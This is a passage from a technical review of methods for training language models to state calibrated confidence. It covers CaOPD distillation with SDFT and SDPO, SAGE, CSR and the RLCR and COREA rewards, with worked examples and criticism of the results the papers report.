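*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such repeated mistakes self-consistent errors. In its tests, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more so. Agreement therefore misses a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. All four types of error-detection method in the study struggled with self-consistent errors.

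Zhang and colleagues do not clearly separate consistency from success when they defend the target in CaOPD. They call consistency among samples the "gold standard" for measuring a model's uncertainty and say that CaOPD adopts it. But their main experiments use a verifier and so measure success, which is a better target.

### Comparing rollouts with an informed answer

For tasks without a verifier, Zhang and colleagues propose teacher-anchored self-consistency. The model writes one reference answer $a_{\text{ref}}$ while it sees the privileged context. The target is the share of ordinary rollouts, written without that context, that match the reference:

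$$\hat\mu_{\text{SC}}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k\equiv a_{\text{ref}}].$$

If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer and the reference is right, the target is 0, as it should be.

This method depends on the context being informative. If the context doesn't help, the reference is just another sample from the same model, and a rollout matches it with probability $\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the chance that the model gives answer $a$. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would match the reference every time and receive a target of 1. A single bad reference also distorts the target for the whole prompt, and sampling more rollouts does not correct it.

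They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with SDFT. A program compared answer letters on the science questions, and a small language-model judge compared tool calls:

| Confidence target | Science accuracy | Science ECE | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SDFT) | 49.1% | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.321 |
| Success rate from the verifier | 50.0% | 0.266 | 70.6% | 0.228 |
| Teacher-anchored agreement | 49.5% | 0.271 | 68.3% | 0.240 |

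Calibration worsened very little without the verifier. The share of pairs in which a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one also fell slightly, from 0.599 to 0.577 on science and from 0.555 to 0.547 on tool use. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slightly worse tool-use results to the judge, which can reject a call that is equivalent to the reference but written differently.

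However, the test still uses labels, although the target is called "unsupervised". Under SDFT, the teacher sees the dataset's reference answer and can copy it. If it copies the letter on a multiple-choice question, an answer matches the teacher's exactly when the verifier would mark it correct, so the two targets are identical. The small difference in ECE mainly shows that the teacher usually repeats the answer it was given. SDPO would have the same problem, because its teacher sees a rollout that a verifier has already marked correct.

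The method could still be useful where developers have one expert answer per prompt but no program that can grade new answers. A harder test would give the teacher only partial help, such as a relevant document, and compare the resulting targets with human grades.

### SAGE measures how spread out the responses are

*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) trains a model to state its uncertainty, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain), without using reference answers. It derives the target from how much 20 responses to the same prompt vary.

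They argue that existing measures of variety make poor training targets. The agreement rate depends only on the size of the largest group, so ten answers split 6–4 score the same as ten split 6–1–1–1–1. Semantic entropy, $-\sum_s p_s\log p_s$ over the groups' shares $p_s$, distinguishes these cases (0.67 and 1.23), but it jumps whenever a borderline answer changes groups. Kernel language entropy instead compares the responses' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It changes smoothly, but two explanations that end in "B" and "C" can have almost the same embedding, so a model that switches between the two may appear certain.

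SAGE (Semantic-Answer Guided Entropy) combines similarity of wording with a comparison of final answers. For responses $i$ and $j$ with embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ and answers $a_i$ and $a_j$, the similarity is

$$M_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i\equiv a_j,\\ c & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and $c$ is 0.8 in the main experiments. The target is the entropy of the eigenvalues $\nu_m$ of the matrix $M/K$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

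$$t(x)=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\nu_m\log\nu_m.$$

If all the responses are alike, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the target is 0. If no two responses have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/K$ and the target is 1.

Suppose eight responses have nearly identical wording, but four answer A and four answer B. With $c=0.8$, the two non-zero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the target uncertainty is 0.16. With $c=0$, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the target is 0.33. The target measures how varied the responses are, on a scale that depends on the settings. It is not the probability of an error, since at least half of the answers are wrong in either case.

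The published results do not quite fit this formula. Lowering $c$ makes responses with different answers less similar, which should raise the target, as it does in the example. But in a test on MATH-500, the average target fell from 0.47 at $c=1$ to 0.19 at $c=0$. The code probably combines the two kinds of similarity differently. Shi and colleagues designed SAGE because they found that kernel language entropy, which is SAGE with $c=1$, gave uncertainty values that were too low, yet it gave the highest average uncertainty in this test.

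### Training only the uncertainty statement

Shi and colleagues first fine-tune the model to use the right output format. They then train it with Group-Uncertainty Preference Optimization (GUPO), which favours the uncertainty statements closest to the target. If response $i$ contains the statement $v_i$ with the value $u_i$, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\bigl(-(u_i-t)^2/T\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl(-(u_j-t)^2/T\bigr)},$$

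and the loss is $-\sum_i w_i\log\pi_\theta(v_i\mid x,z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the reasoning and answer before the statement. The constant $T$ controls how strongly training prefers the best statements. For example, with a target of 0.5 and $T=0.1$, stated uncertainties of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 have weights of 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15. The model becomes more likely to write 0.4 in this situation.

The loss covers only the tokens of the uncertainty statement, so it does not directly reward or penalise an answer. Training can also reinforce only numbers that the model already produces. For example, if every response states 0.1, all the weights are equal, so training reinforces 0.1 whatever the target is.

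The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table compares four targets under the same training method. Each cell gives ECE, then accuracy among the half of the answers with the lowest stated uncertainty:

| Target | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.301 / 24.0% | 0.252 / 70.0% | 0.252 / 54.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.316 / 18.0% | 0.282 / 72.0% | 0.247 / 54.0% |
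| Kernel language entropy | 0.205 / 18.0% | 0.035 / 72.0% | 0.227 / 52.0% |
| SAGE | 0.113 / 57.0% | 0.024 / 74.0% | 0.031 / 65.0% |

The ECE values appear to measure distance from the training target rather than from correctness. In the MATH-500 run with $c=0$, the model's mean stated uncertainty was 0.000, so an ordinary ECE would equal its error rate. The reported ECE was 0.178, but the accuracy figures imply that at least 35% of the answers were wrong. The average target in that run was 0.193, much closer to the reported value. Each run therefore seems to be scored against its own target, so a low ECE shows that the model learned the target but doesn't show whether the target was good.

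Accuracy among the most confident answers does depend on correctness, but the evidence from it is mixed. On MATH-500, SAGE leads both entropy targets by one problem out of 50. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, SAGE's lead is too large to come from better ranking alone. Among the most confident 80% of answers, 41.2% were right with SAGE and 16.3% with kernel language entropy. The two methods could have had equal overall accuracy only if nearly all of the remaining 20% were wrong with SAGE and right with kernel language entropy. The two sets of answers therefore almost certainly differed in accuracy, although Shi and colleagues describe them as coming from one pool.

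The best evidence for SAGE comes from TriviaQA. Accuracy among the most confident 80% of answers was similar for all four targets, from 48.0% to 50.6%, but among the most confident half it was much higher for SAGE. In this test, SAGE's measure of variety helped identify answers likely to be right.

However, the target does not distinguish stable mistakes from stable correct answers. Eight identical wrong responses have zero entropy, so the model learns to state complete certainty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "stable but wrong" and present SAGE as a complement to methods that check correctness.

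### Training the answers so that agreement becomes informative

Yu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains a model so that its right answers to a question agree with each other and its wrong answers differ. The model does not state a confidence. Yu and colleagues dropped stated confidence after finding that a Llama model they had trained with RLCR, which rewards stated confidence that matches correctness, gave different confidences when it repeated the same answer to a question.

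Let $J(a,b)$ be 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise, and let $a^*$ be the reference answer. Rollout $j$ receives the reward

$$r_j=J(a_j,a^*)-\frac{\lambda(t)}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(J(a_j,a_i),\,J(a_j,a^*)\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for a correct answer. CE is the binary cross-entropy, a logarithmic penalty that here treats another rollout's agreement with rollout $j$ as a prediction that $j$ is right. With values of exactly 0 and 1, the penalty is zero when the prediction matches the outcome and infinite when it doesn't, so an implementation must cap it. After capping, a right rollout loses reward for each rollout that disagrees with it, and a wrong rollout loses reward for each one that agrees.

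Suppose five of eight rollouts are right and three share one wrong answer. Each right rollout has three mismatches with the other seven, and each wrong rollout has two. If the three wrong answers were all different, the wrong rollouts would have no mismatches. The reward therefore discourages repeated mistakes, which make agreement misleading.

CSR also requires a reference answer for every training question, but it can make agreement more useful on later questions that have none.

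The calibration term would harm accuracy if used alone. When few rollouts are right, the model can avoid most of the penalty by giving a different wrong answer each time. In an experiment with only this term, AUROC became very high but accuracy collapsed. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the correctness reward and increase the weight $\lambda(t)$ gradually during training.

In use, the trained model answers each question eight times, and a judge groups the answers. Confidence is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the semantic entropy. It equals 1 if all the answers agree and $1/n$ if they divide evenly into $n$ groups. A seven-to-one split gives 0.69, which is lower than the most common answer's share of 0.875.

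Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on new HotpotQA questions and three unfamiliar question sets. The table gives average ECE and AUROC over all four:

| Model | Before training | RLVR | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 / 0.752 | 0.073 / 0.755 | 0.175 / 0.619 | 0.056 / 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.095 / 0.775 | 0.094 / 0.769 | 0.144 / 0.675 | 0.062 / 0.832 |
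| Mistral-7B | 0.085 / 0.764 | 0.065 / 0.751 | 0.144 / 0.651 | 0.047 / 0.807 |

CSR had the best averages for all three models. The fairest comparison is with the original models and RLVR, since these also used eight samples and semantic entropy. CSR's improvement over them shows that training made agreement among samples more informative. On HotpotQA, CSR was less accurate than RLVR for Llama (27.5% against 30.3%) and Qwen (24.1% against 26.4%), but not for Mistral.

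The comparison with RLCR is less even because AUROC measured different things. The RLCR model gave one answer and then stated its confidence, and AUROC measured how well that confidence predicted whether the answer was correct. For the sampling methods, AUROC measured how well confidence predicted whether more than half of the eight answers were correct. The original models, which had no calibration training, also beat RLCR in this comparison, so much of CSR's advantage over RLCR may come from sampling.

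Yu and colleagues report that CSR, even with eight answers, used fewer tokens per question than RLCR (294 against 785 for Llama). But CSR prompts the model for a short answer with no explanation, whereas RLCR has it write out its reasoning and an analysis of its uncertainty. The count also covers only the prompt and the model's output, not the judge's comparison of the answers.

### When agreement can stand in for correctness

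A verifier's success rate estimates correctness, and so does teacher-anchored agreement if the reference answer is reliable. Answer frequency, semantic entropy and SAGE measure only consistency. CSR also measures consistency when it is used, but its training used correctness labels to bring consistency closer to correctness.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect consistency to track correctness in some models. It predicts that ordinary pre-training will often make a model calibrated over the meanings of its answers. For example, an answer whose meaning appears in 70% of a model's samples should be right about 70% of the time. The argument requires that the model be trained to predict text with the standard cross-entropy loss, and that it implicitly represent how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first token.

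Neither condition is safe to assume for current reasoning models. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning but doesn't rule it out. It also predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning will break the mechanism, because a model may be unable to predict its answers before working through a problem.

Results from post-trained models suggest that agreement can still work on some tasks, especially those where the models are usually right. Before CSR training, the three models in Yu and colleagues' experiments had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.06 on TriviaQA, where they answered 58% to 70% of questions correctly. On HotpotQA, where they answered only 18% to 24% correctly, their ECE was 0.16 to 0.18.

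Developers who want to use agreement between rollouts as a confidence target should check it on a labelled sample of similar prompts. If the model is wrong on 20 of every 100 prompts where all its rollouts agree, the target for unanimous agreement should be 0.8 instead of 1.0. This corrects the average confidence, but it doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that different models often make different self-consistent errors, and that adding information from a second model's internal activations made these errors considerably easier to detect. For prompts without a verifier, a reference answer from another model may therefore be more useful than more samples from the same one.

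## Teaching the target by distillation

CaOPD runs inside an existing distillation method, changing the confidence number in two places and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested it with SDFT and SDPO, in which the teacher is given a correct answer and the student learns to copy the teacher's certainty.

### The two host methods

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDFT, a method designed to teach a model new skills from expert demonstrations without making it forget old ones. SDFT is ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, followed by an instruction to answer "with a response of your own, including the thinking process".

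SDFT depends on the demonstration making the teacher much better than the student. On ToolAlpaca, where a model must turn a user's request into the right software call, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples by itself and 100% with a demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher was doing more than copying the final call. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. A larger shift usually means more forgetting.

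SDPO needs a verifier but no demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have the model write a group of responses to each question. A response the verifier marks correct then goes into the teacher's prompt as the "Correct solution". If the response being trained on is itself correct, the prompt uses that same response as the solution. The prompt can also include feedback, such as an error message from a failed program.

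The SDPO teacher writes nothing. It calculates how probable each token of the student's response is, given the extra context, which is much faster than generating a new response. Each possible next token $v$ then has the advantage

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the solution or feedback. In five hours of training on chemistry questions, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.2% to 80.9%, while GRPO reached 74.5%.

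The extra context does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks. The average score was 26.3% when the teacher saw feedback from running the code and 30.4% when it saw only the prompt. Scores varied widely between the three runs, but they were lower with feedback in each one.

Both host methods normally use a slowly updated average of the student's weights as the teacher's weights. On coding problems, SDPO reached 49.3% with this average and 36.1% with the student's latest weights, and training with the latest weights eventually diverged.

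The two methods also differ from CaOPD in the loss they use in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with reverse KL but find that forward KL works best. Hübotter and colleagues recommend the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence because it makes training more stable. Zhang and colleagues use reverse KL with both hosts.

### CaOPD step by step

For each training prompt, CaOPD does the following:

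1. **Sample and mark rollouts.** The current student writes eight responses, and the verifier marks them. If five are right, the target is 0.625.
2. **Draw the training response.** The student writes another response, still without any privileged context. Suppose it ends with "Confidence: 1.0".
3. **Overwrite the student's number.** The program replaces 1.0 with 0.625. The reasoning and the answer stay as they are, even if the answer is wrong.
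4. **Overwrite the teacher's number.** The demonstration or successful rollout in the teacher's context also ends with a confidence, often 1.0. The program replaces that number with 0.625 too.
5. **Compare the predictions.** The student and the teacher each compute next-token probabilities at every position of the revised response, and the program adds up the reverse KL divergences.
6. **Update the weights.** The optimizer changes the student to reduce this loss, and the teacher's averaged weights then move 5% of the way towards the student's.

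Sampling a separate response for training fits SDFT more naturally than SDPO, which normally trains on the same rollouts it grades. If an implementation trains on one of the eight graded responses instead, that response's own grade makes up an eighth of its target.

Write $\tilde y$ for the revised response, $\tilde z$ for the revised teacher context and $\bar\theta$ for the teacher's averaged weights. The divergence at position $t$ is

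$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde y_{<t},x)\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid \tilde y_{<t},x,\tilde z)\bigr),$$

and the loss splits into two sums:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CaOPD}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\underbrace{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}_a}D_t}_{\text{reasoning and answer}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}_c}D_t}_{\text{confidence}}\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_a$ contains the positions of the reasoning and answer, and $\mathcal{I}_c$ contains those of the confidence statement. The formula is the ordinary distillation loss, except that the text and the teacher's context have changed.

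### One confidence position in numbers

Suppose each confidence number is a single token and the target is 0.6. The student gives "1.0" a probability of 0.9, "0.6" a probability of 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.05. The revised teacher has the first two the other way round, with 0.05 on "1.0" and 0.9 on "0.6". The loss at this position is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.05}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.9}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.05}\approx 2.46\text{ nats}.$$

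If training leads the student to assign probability 0.5 to "1.0" and 0.45 to "0.6", the loss falls to 0.84. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Without the replacement, the teacher would favour "1.0" too, and training would remove what little doubt the student still expressed.

Reverse KL teaches slowly when the student is already almost certain. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. If $s$ is the student's distribution and $t$ the teacher's, the derivative of the reverse KL with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

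$$s(v)\left[\log\frac{s(v)}{t(v)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,t)\right].$$

For "0.6" in the example, this derivative is −0.27, so gradient descent raises the token's logit. If the student instead gives "1.0" a probability of 0.999 and "0.6" only 0.0005, the loss rises to 2.99 nats, but the derivative for "0.6" shrinks to −0.005 because the formula has the student's own probability for the token as a factor. Under forward KL, the derivative is $s(v)-t(v)$, which is −0.85 in the first case and −0.90 in the second.

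Qwen3-8B started with a mean confidence of 0.97 on tool use, so this weakness could matter in practice. CaOPD still lowered that confidence, but forward KL might lower it in fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two.

### Why the teacher's number matters most

Overwriting the student's number doesn't change how the first token of the confidence is predicted, because a model predicts each token from the text before it, and the text up to "Confidence:" is the same with or without the replacement. The student learns to begin with "0" instead of "1" only if the teacher assigns "0" a higher probability, and the teacher does so only because its context now contains 0.625.

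Overwriting the response changes the context for the digits that follow. If the student's "1.0" stayed in place, every later position would come after a "1", and the teacher would continue with ".0". With 0.625 in the response, the later positions come after "0." and "0.6", so the student also learns which digits belong there.

CaOPD therefore relies on the teacher to copy a number from its context. *iSDFT* (2026), a later variant of SDFT, points out that plain SDFT treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution at each position, so a student can at best match the teacher's copy. The SDFT prompt makes accurate copying less certain because it asks for a new response instead of a repetition. The teacher might also lower the confidence because the student's answer differs from the demonstration. The target would then contain some information about the individual answer, not only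 about the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the teacher reproduces the number, but plain SDFT gives indirect evidence that it usually does. With 1.0 in the teacher's context, Qwen3-8B learned to state almost exactly 1.0 after nearly every tool call, whether the call was right or wrong.

How strongly the teacher copies the number in its context affects what the student learns, because reverse KL combines the teacher's predictions by a geometric mean. Suppose the student cannot tell apart a group of prompts on which it succeeds 60% of the time. Eight rollouts give nine possible targets, from 0 to 1. If the teacher assigns probability 0.96 to the number in its context and 0.005 to each of the other eight, the ratio is 192. The student's best probability for writing $v$ is then proportional to $192^{w_v}$, where $w_v$ is the share of these prompts with target $v$.

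The most common target is 0.625, at 28% of the prompts, and the student would write it 23% of the time. It would also write 0.0 about 5% of the time, although fewer than one target in a thousand is 0. Its average confidence would be 0.55 instead of 0.6. Greedy decoding would still give 0.625. A teacher that copied more reliably would leave less probability on stray numbers such as 0.0.

When all eight rollouts fail, the target is 0, but the SDPO teacher has no number to copy because Hübotter and colleagues leave the solution out of its prompt. Multiple-choice questions usually produce no error message either, so the teacher's prompt contains little more than the student's, and nothing that favours 0. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they handle questions on which every rollout fails, which are the ones where low confidence matters most.

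### Results with each host method

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, with its separate thinking mode turned off, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca and on four-option chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, a collection of science questions. Each cell in the table gives the value for the host method alone and then with CaOPD. The overconfidence gap is in percentage points:

| Host, model and task | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Overconfidence gap |
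|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.477 → 0.281 | 48.1 → −11.8 |
| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.320 → 0.242 | 32.0 → −0.7 |
| SDFT, Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.423 → 0.260 | 43.0 → 8.1 |
| SDFT, Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.303 → 0.186 | 30.5 → 17.0 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.177 → 0.134 | 12.9 → −3.3 |
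| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, tool use | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.303 → 0.164 | 31.1 → −5.7 |
| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.281 → 0.210 | 31.9 → 22.7 |
| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.308 → 0.197 | 30.5 → 11.0 |

CaOPD lowered ECE and the Brier score in all eight comparisons. The smallest improvement in ECE, 0.016, was for Qwen3-8B with SDPO on chemistry, where SDPO had already raised accuracy to 81%, leaving little overconfidence to remove. On tool use, where SDPO hardly improved accuracy, CaOPD more than halved ECE.

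With SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B's mean confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.228 because large overconfidence on some answers and large underconfidence on others cancelled out in the mean.

A stricter test is to compare CaOPD's Brier scores with those of a model that always states its average accuracy. With SDFT, CaOPD did worse than this constant in three of four cases. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.242 on tool use, compared with 0.208 for a constant confidence of 0.706. With SDPO, CaOPD beat the constant in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.04. The constant has an advantage, because choosing it requires knowing the model's accuracy on the test. Even so, the SDPO results are the better evidence that CaOPD teaches the model to tell which questions it can answer.

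The strict ranking score that Zhang and colleagues use gives no credit for ties. It rose in all eight comparisons, but a model can raise it just by stating more varied confidence values. Random values without ties would score 0.5, and the CaOPD models scored between 0.555 and 0.669.

AUROC gives half credit for ties, so it lies between the strict score $s$ and $(1+s)/2$. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT on tool use, the strict score rose from 0.085 to 0.555. AUROC therefore definitely improved, since it was at most 0.543 before and at least 0.555 after. In the other seven comparisons the possible ranges overlap, so the strict scores alone cannot show whether AUROC improved.

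Two of the baseline results are inconsistent. ECE can never be smaller than the size of the overconfidence gap, but for SDPO without CaOPD, the reported gap is larger than ECE for Qwen3-8B on tool use (0.311 against 0.298) and for Olmo on chemistry (0.319 against 0.286). The two measures probably come from different runs or checkpoints. The discrepancy is too small to explain the large drop in ECE on tool use, but for Olmo on chemistry it is 0.033, and ECE drops by only 0.045.

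The Olmo baseline on chemistry is also weak. Hübotter and colleagues reached 80.0% with SDPO on the same model and subject, compared with 63.0% here. The two figures are not directly comparable, because theirs is the best result within five hours of training with tuned settings, and their prompt did not ask for a confidence number. But a better-trained baseline would have been less overconfident to begin with, and CaOPD might have had a smaller effect, as it did for Qwen3-8B. The teacher's missing confidence number may also partly explain why Olmo remained overconfident by 22.7 points with SDPO on chemistry, compared with 8.1 with SDFT.

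### How separate are reasoning and confidence?

Zhang and colleagues describe target replacement as a "clean decoupling" of the model's answer from the confidence it states. The order of the text partly supports this, because the confidence comes last and changing it does not alter the text from which the student predicts its reasoning and answer. The solution in the teacher's context also keeps its original reasoning.

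However, the teacher reads its whole context before it scores the student's first word, so it might treat a solution labelled 0.25 as less reliable than the same solution labelled 1.0 and follow it less closely. Zhang and colleagues call the reasoning part of the loss "effectively identical" to the original, which allows for a small difference. One could measure that difference by scoring the same response with each number in the teacher's context and comparing the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, but they do not report such a test.

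The two parts of the loss also update the same weights, so training the model to write 0.25 after a certain kind of question changes parameters that it uses for reasoning too. The separation is therefore approximate and has to be judged by the model's accuracy.

CaOPD does not appear to seriously harm accuracy. During training with SDPO, accuracy with CaOPD stayed close to accuracy without it. In the final results, CaOPD changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.7 points.

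A gain or loss of a few points in these tests would be hard to distinguish from chance. Every accuracy in the SDFT comparison is a multiple of 1/210 on chemistry and 1/68 on tool use, which suggests test sets of 210 and 68 questions with one answer each. If so, Qwen3-8B's 3.0-point gain on tool use is two questions and Olmo's 4.5-point gain is three. The standard error of one accuracy figure is about 5.6 points on tool use and 3.4 on chemistry.

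Zhang and colleagues also claim that the model keeps sharp token probabilities while it reasons and that its uncertainty appears only in the confidence statement. Their evidence is again the accuracy curve, which cannot show this, because Li and colleagues found very different patterns of token confidence in models with similar majority-vote accuracy. Testing the claim would require measuring the entropy of the reasoning tokens with and without CaOPD.

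### From 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues also added CaOPD to SDFT for the six Qwen3 model sizes whose mean confidence had stayed near 1.0 under plain SDFT. With CaOPD, mean confidence rose as the models became more accurate, and both the Brier score and the strict ranking score were better than with plain SDFT across the range of sizes.

Larger models learned the confidence target faster. The training loss of the 14B and 32B models fell to a low level within about 50 steps, while the two smallest models had noisier training and a higher final loss. At first, only 50% to 80% of the small models' responses contained a confidence number that a program could read, but this share passed 90% within 100 steps. It probably helped that every revised response ends with a correctly written number.

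CaOPD lowered the smallest model's confidence too far. The 0.6B model answered about 58% of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "faithfully reflecting" the model's limits, but the model understated its accuracy by about 28 percentage points. With plain SDFT, the same model stated a confidence of 1.0 while failing nearly half the time, so CaOPD made the error smaller but reversed its direction.

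This matters for the use they propose, in which a small model answers the questions it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger, more expensive one. If the small model sent on every question where its confidence was below 0.5, the larger model would receive many that the small one could have answered. Developers could correct the average confidence by fitting a new scale on labelled questions, as long as the model still gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

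### Other changes to the same training methods

All the CaOPD results above come from its developers' paper, dated 18 April 2026. Other researchers have since modified the host methods for different reasons, and some of their changes would affect how CaOPD could work with those methods.

*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) uses the GRPO loss for right responses and the SDPO loss for wrong responses that the teacher has useful context for. Adding CaOPD only to the SDPO part would teach the model what confidence to state after wrong answers, but not after right ones. The GRPO part would then need its own confidence reward.

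*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) uses pass rates to weight self-distillation. A pass rate is an empirical success rate, so a program that computes it for the weights could also use it as a confidence target.

*SPOT*, a method from August 2026, uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting the teacher's token probabilities according to which continuations lead to success. This is meant to improve reasoning and keep several plausible solutions available, and it does not train the model to state a confidence.

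## Teaching the target by reward

Reinforcement learning can teach the same confidence targets as distillation. The model writes its own confidence score, and the reward falls as that score moves away from the target. The published methods differ mainly in which target they use and how they measure the distance from it.

### The reward formulas

For rollout $i$, let $R_i$ be the verifier's mark, $q_i$ the stated confidence and $\hat\mu$ the share of right answers among all the rollouts for the prompt. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, rewards a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

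$$r_i^{\text{RLCR}}=R_i-(q_i-R_i)^2.$$

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* implements it, training starts from a model that has already been through ordinary RLVR, and the new reward covers only the confidence. A clipped logarithmic reward has the form

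$$r_i^{\text{log}}=R_i\log\max(q_i,\varepsilon)+(1-R_i)\log\max(1-q_i,\varepsilon),$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the model states 1.0 and is wrong. Clipping makes the score slightly improper near the ends of the scale. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for example, a model with more than about a 97% chance of being right does best by writing 1.0.

COREA compares the confidence with the group's success rate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, developed it for a small model that passes hard questions to a larger one. The reward is

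$$r_i^{\text{COREA}}=R_i+F_i-d(q_i,\hat\mu),$$

where $F_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for following the required format. They tested three distances:

$$d_{\text{abs}}=|q_i-\hat\mu|,\qquad d_{\text{sq}}=(q_i-\hat\mu)^2,\qquad d_{\text{KL}}=\hat\mu\log\frac{\hat\mu}{q_i}+(1-\hat\mu)\log\frac{1-\hat\mu}{1-q_i}.$$

The KL distance is infinite if the model states 1.0 on a prompt it sometimes fails, so in practice they clip and rescale it. Their main version uses the absolute distance instead. Absolute error teaches a model to state 0 or 1 when the target is whether a single attempt was correct. It does much less harm when the target is the success rate over a group of rollouts, because the best confidence to state is then the median of the success rates the group could produce. For a true rate of 0.6 and eight rollouts, that median is 0.625.

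Suppose five of eight rollouts are right. Three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones state 0.9, and the rest state 0.6. The table gives each rollout's reward, leaving out the format score, which is the same for all eight:

| Rollouts | Confidence | RLCR | COREA, absolute | COREA, squared | COREA, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.732 |
| 2 right | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
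| 2 wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.275 | −0.076 | −0.268 |
| 1 wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.025 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

RLCR rewards a stated confidence of 0.9 more than one of 0.6 when the answer is right, and less when it is wrong. COREA rewards 0.6 more whether the answer is right or wrong, because 0.6 is closer to the model's measured success rate of 0.625.

### From rewards to updates

GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The RLCR advantages, in the order of the table's rows, are 0.84, 0.65, −1.46 and −0.89. With COREA's absolute distance, they are 0.55, 1.05, −1.42 and −0.92.

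Each advantage applies to every token in its rollout, so the COREA update makes "0.9" more likely in the three right rollouts, although 0.9 is too high. The two wrong rollouts make it less likely, and their effect is larger. Summed over the group, the advantages are about −1.2 for "0.9" and +1.2 for "0.6". Part of this difference is luck, because answers with 0.6 happened to be right slightly more often in this group than answers with 0.9. A plain right-or-wrong reward would also have favoured 0.6, by about 0.3.

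Such luck averages out over many groups if the number comes after the answer. The answer is already right or wrong by then, so the choice of number cannot change the correctness reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* shows that, for a given response text, this reward adds noise but has no expected effect on which number the model learns to write. Including a rollout's own reward in the group mean only shrinks the expected update, to 7/8 of its size for eight rollouts.

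### Why a group target gives a weak signal

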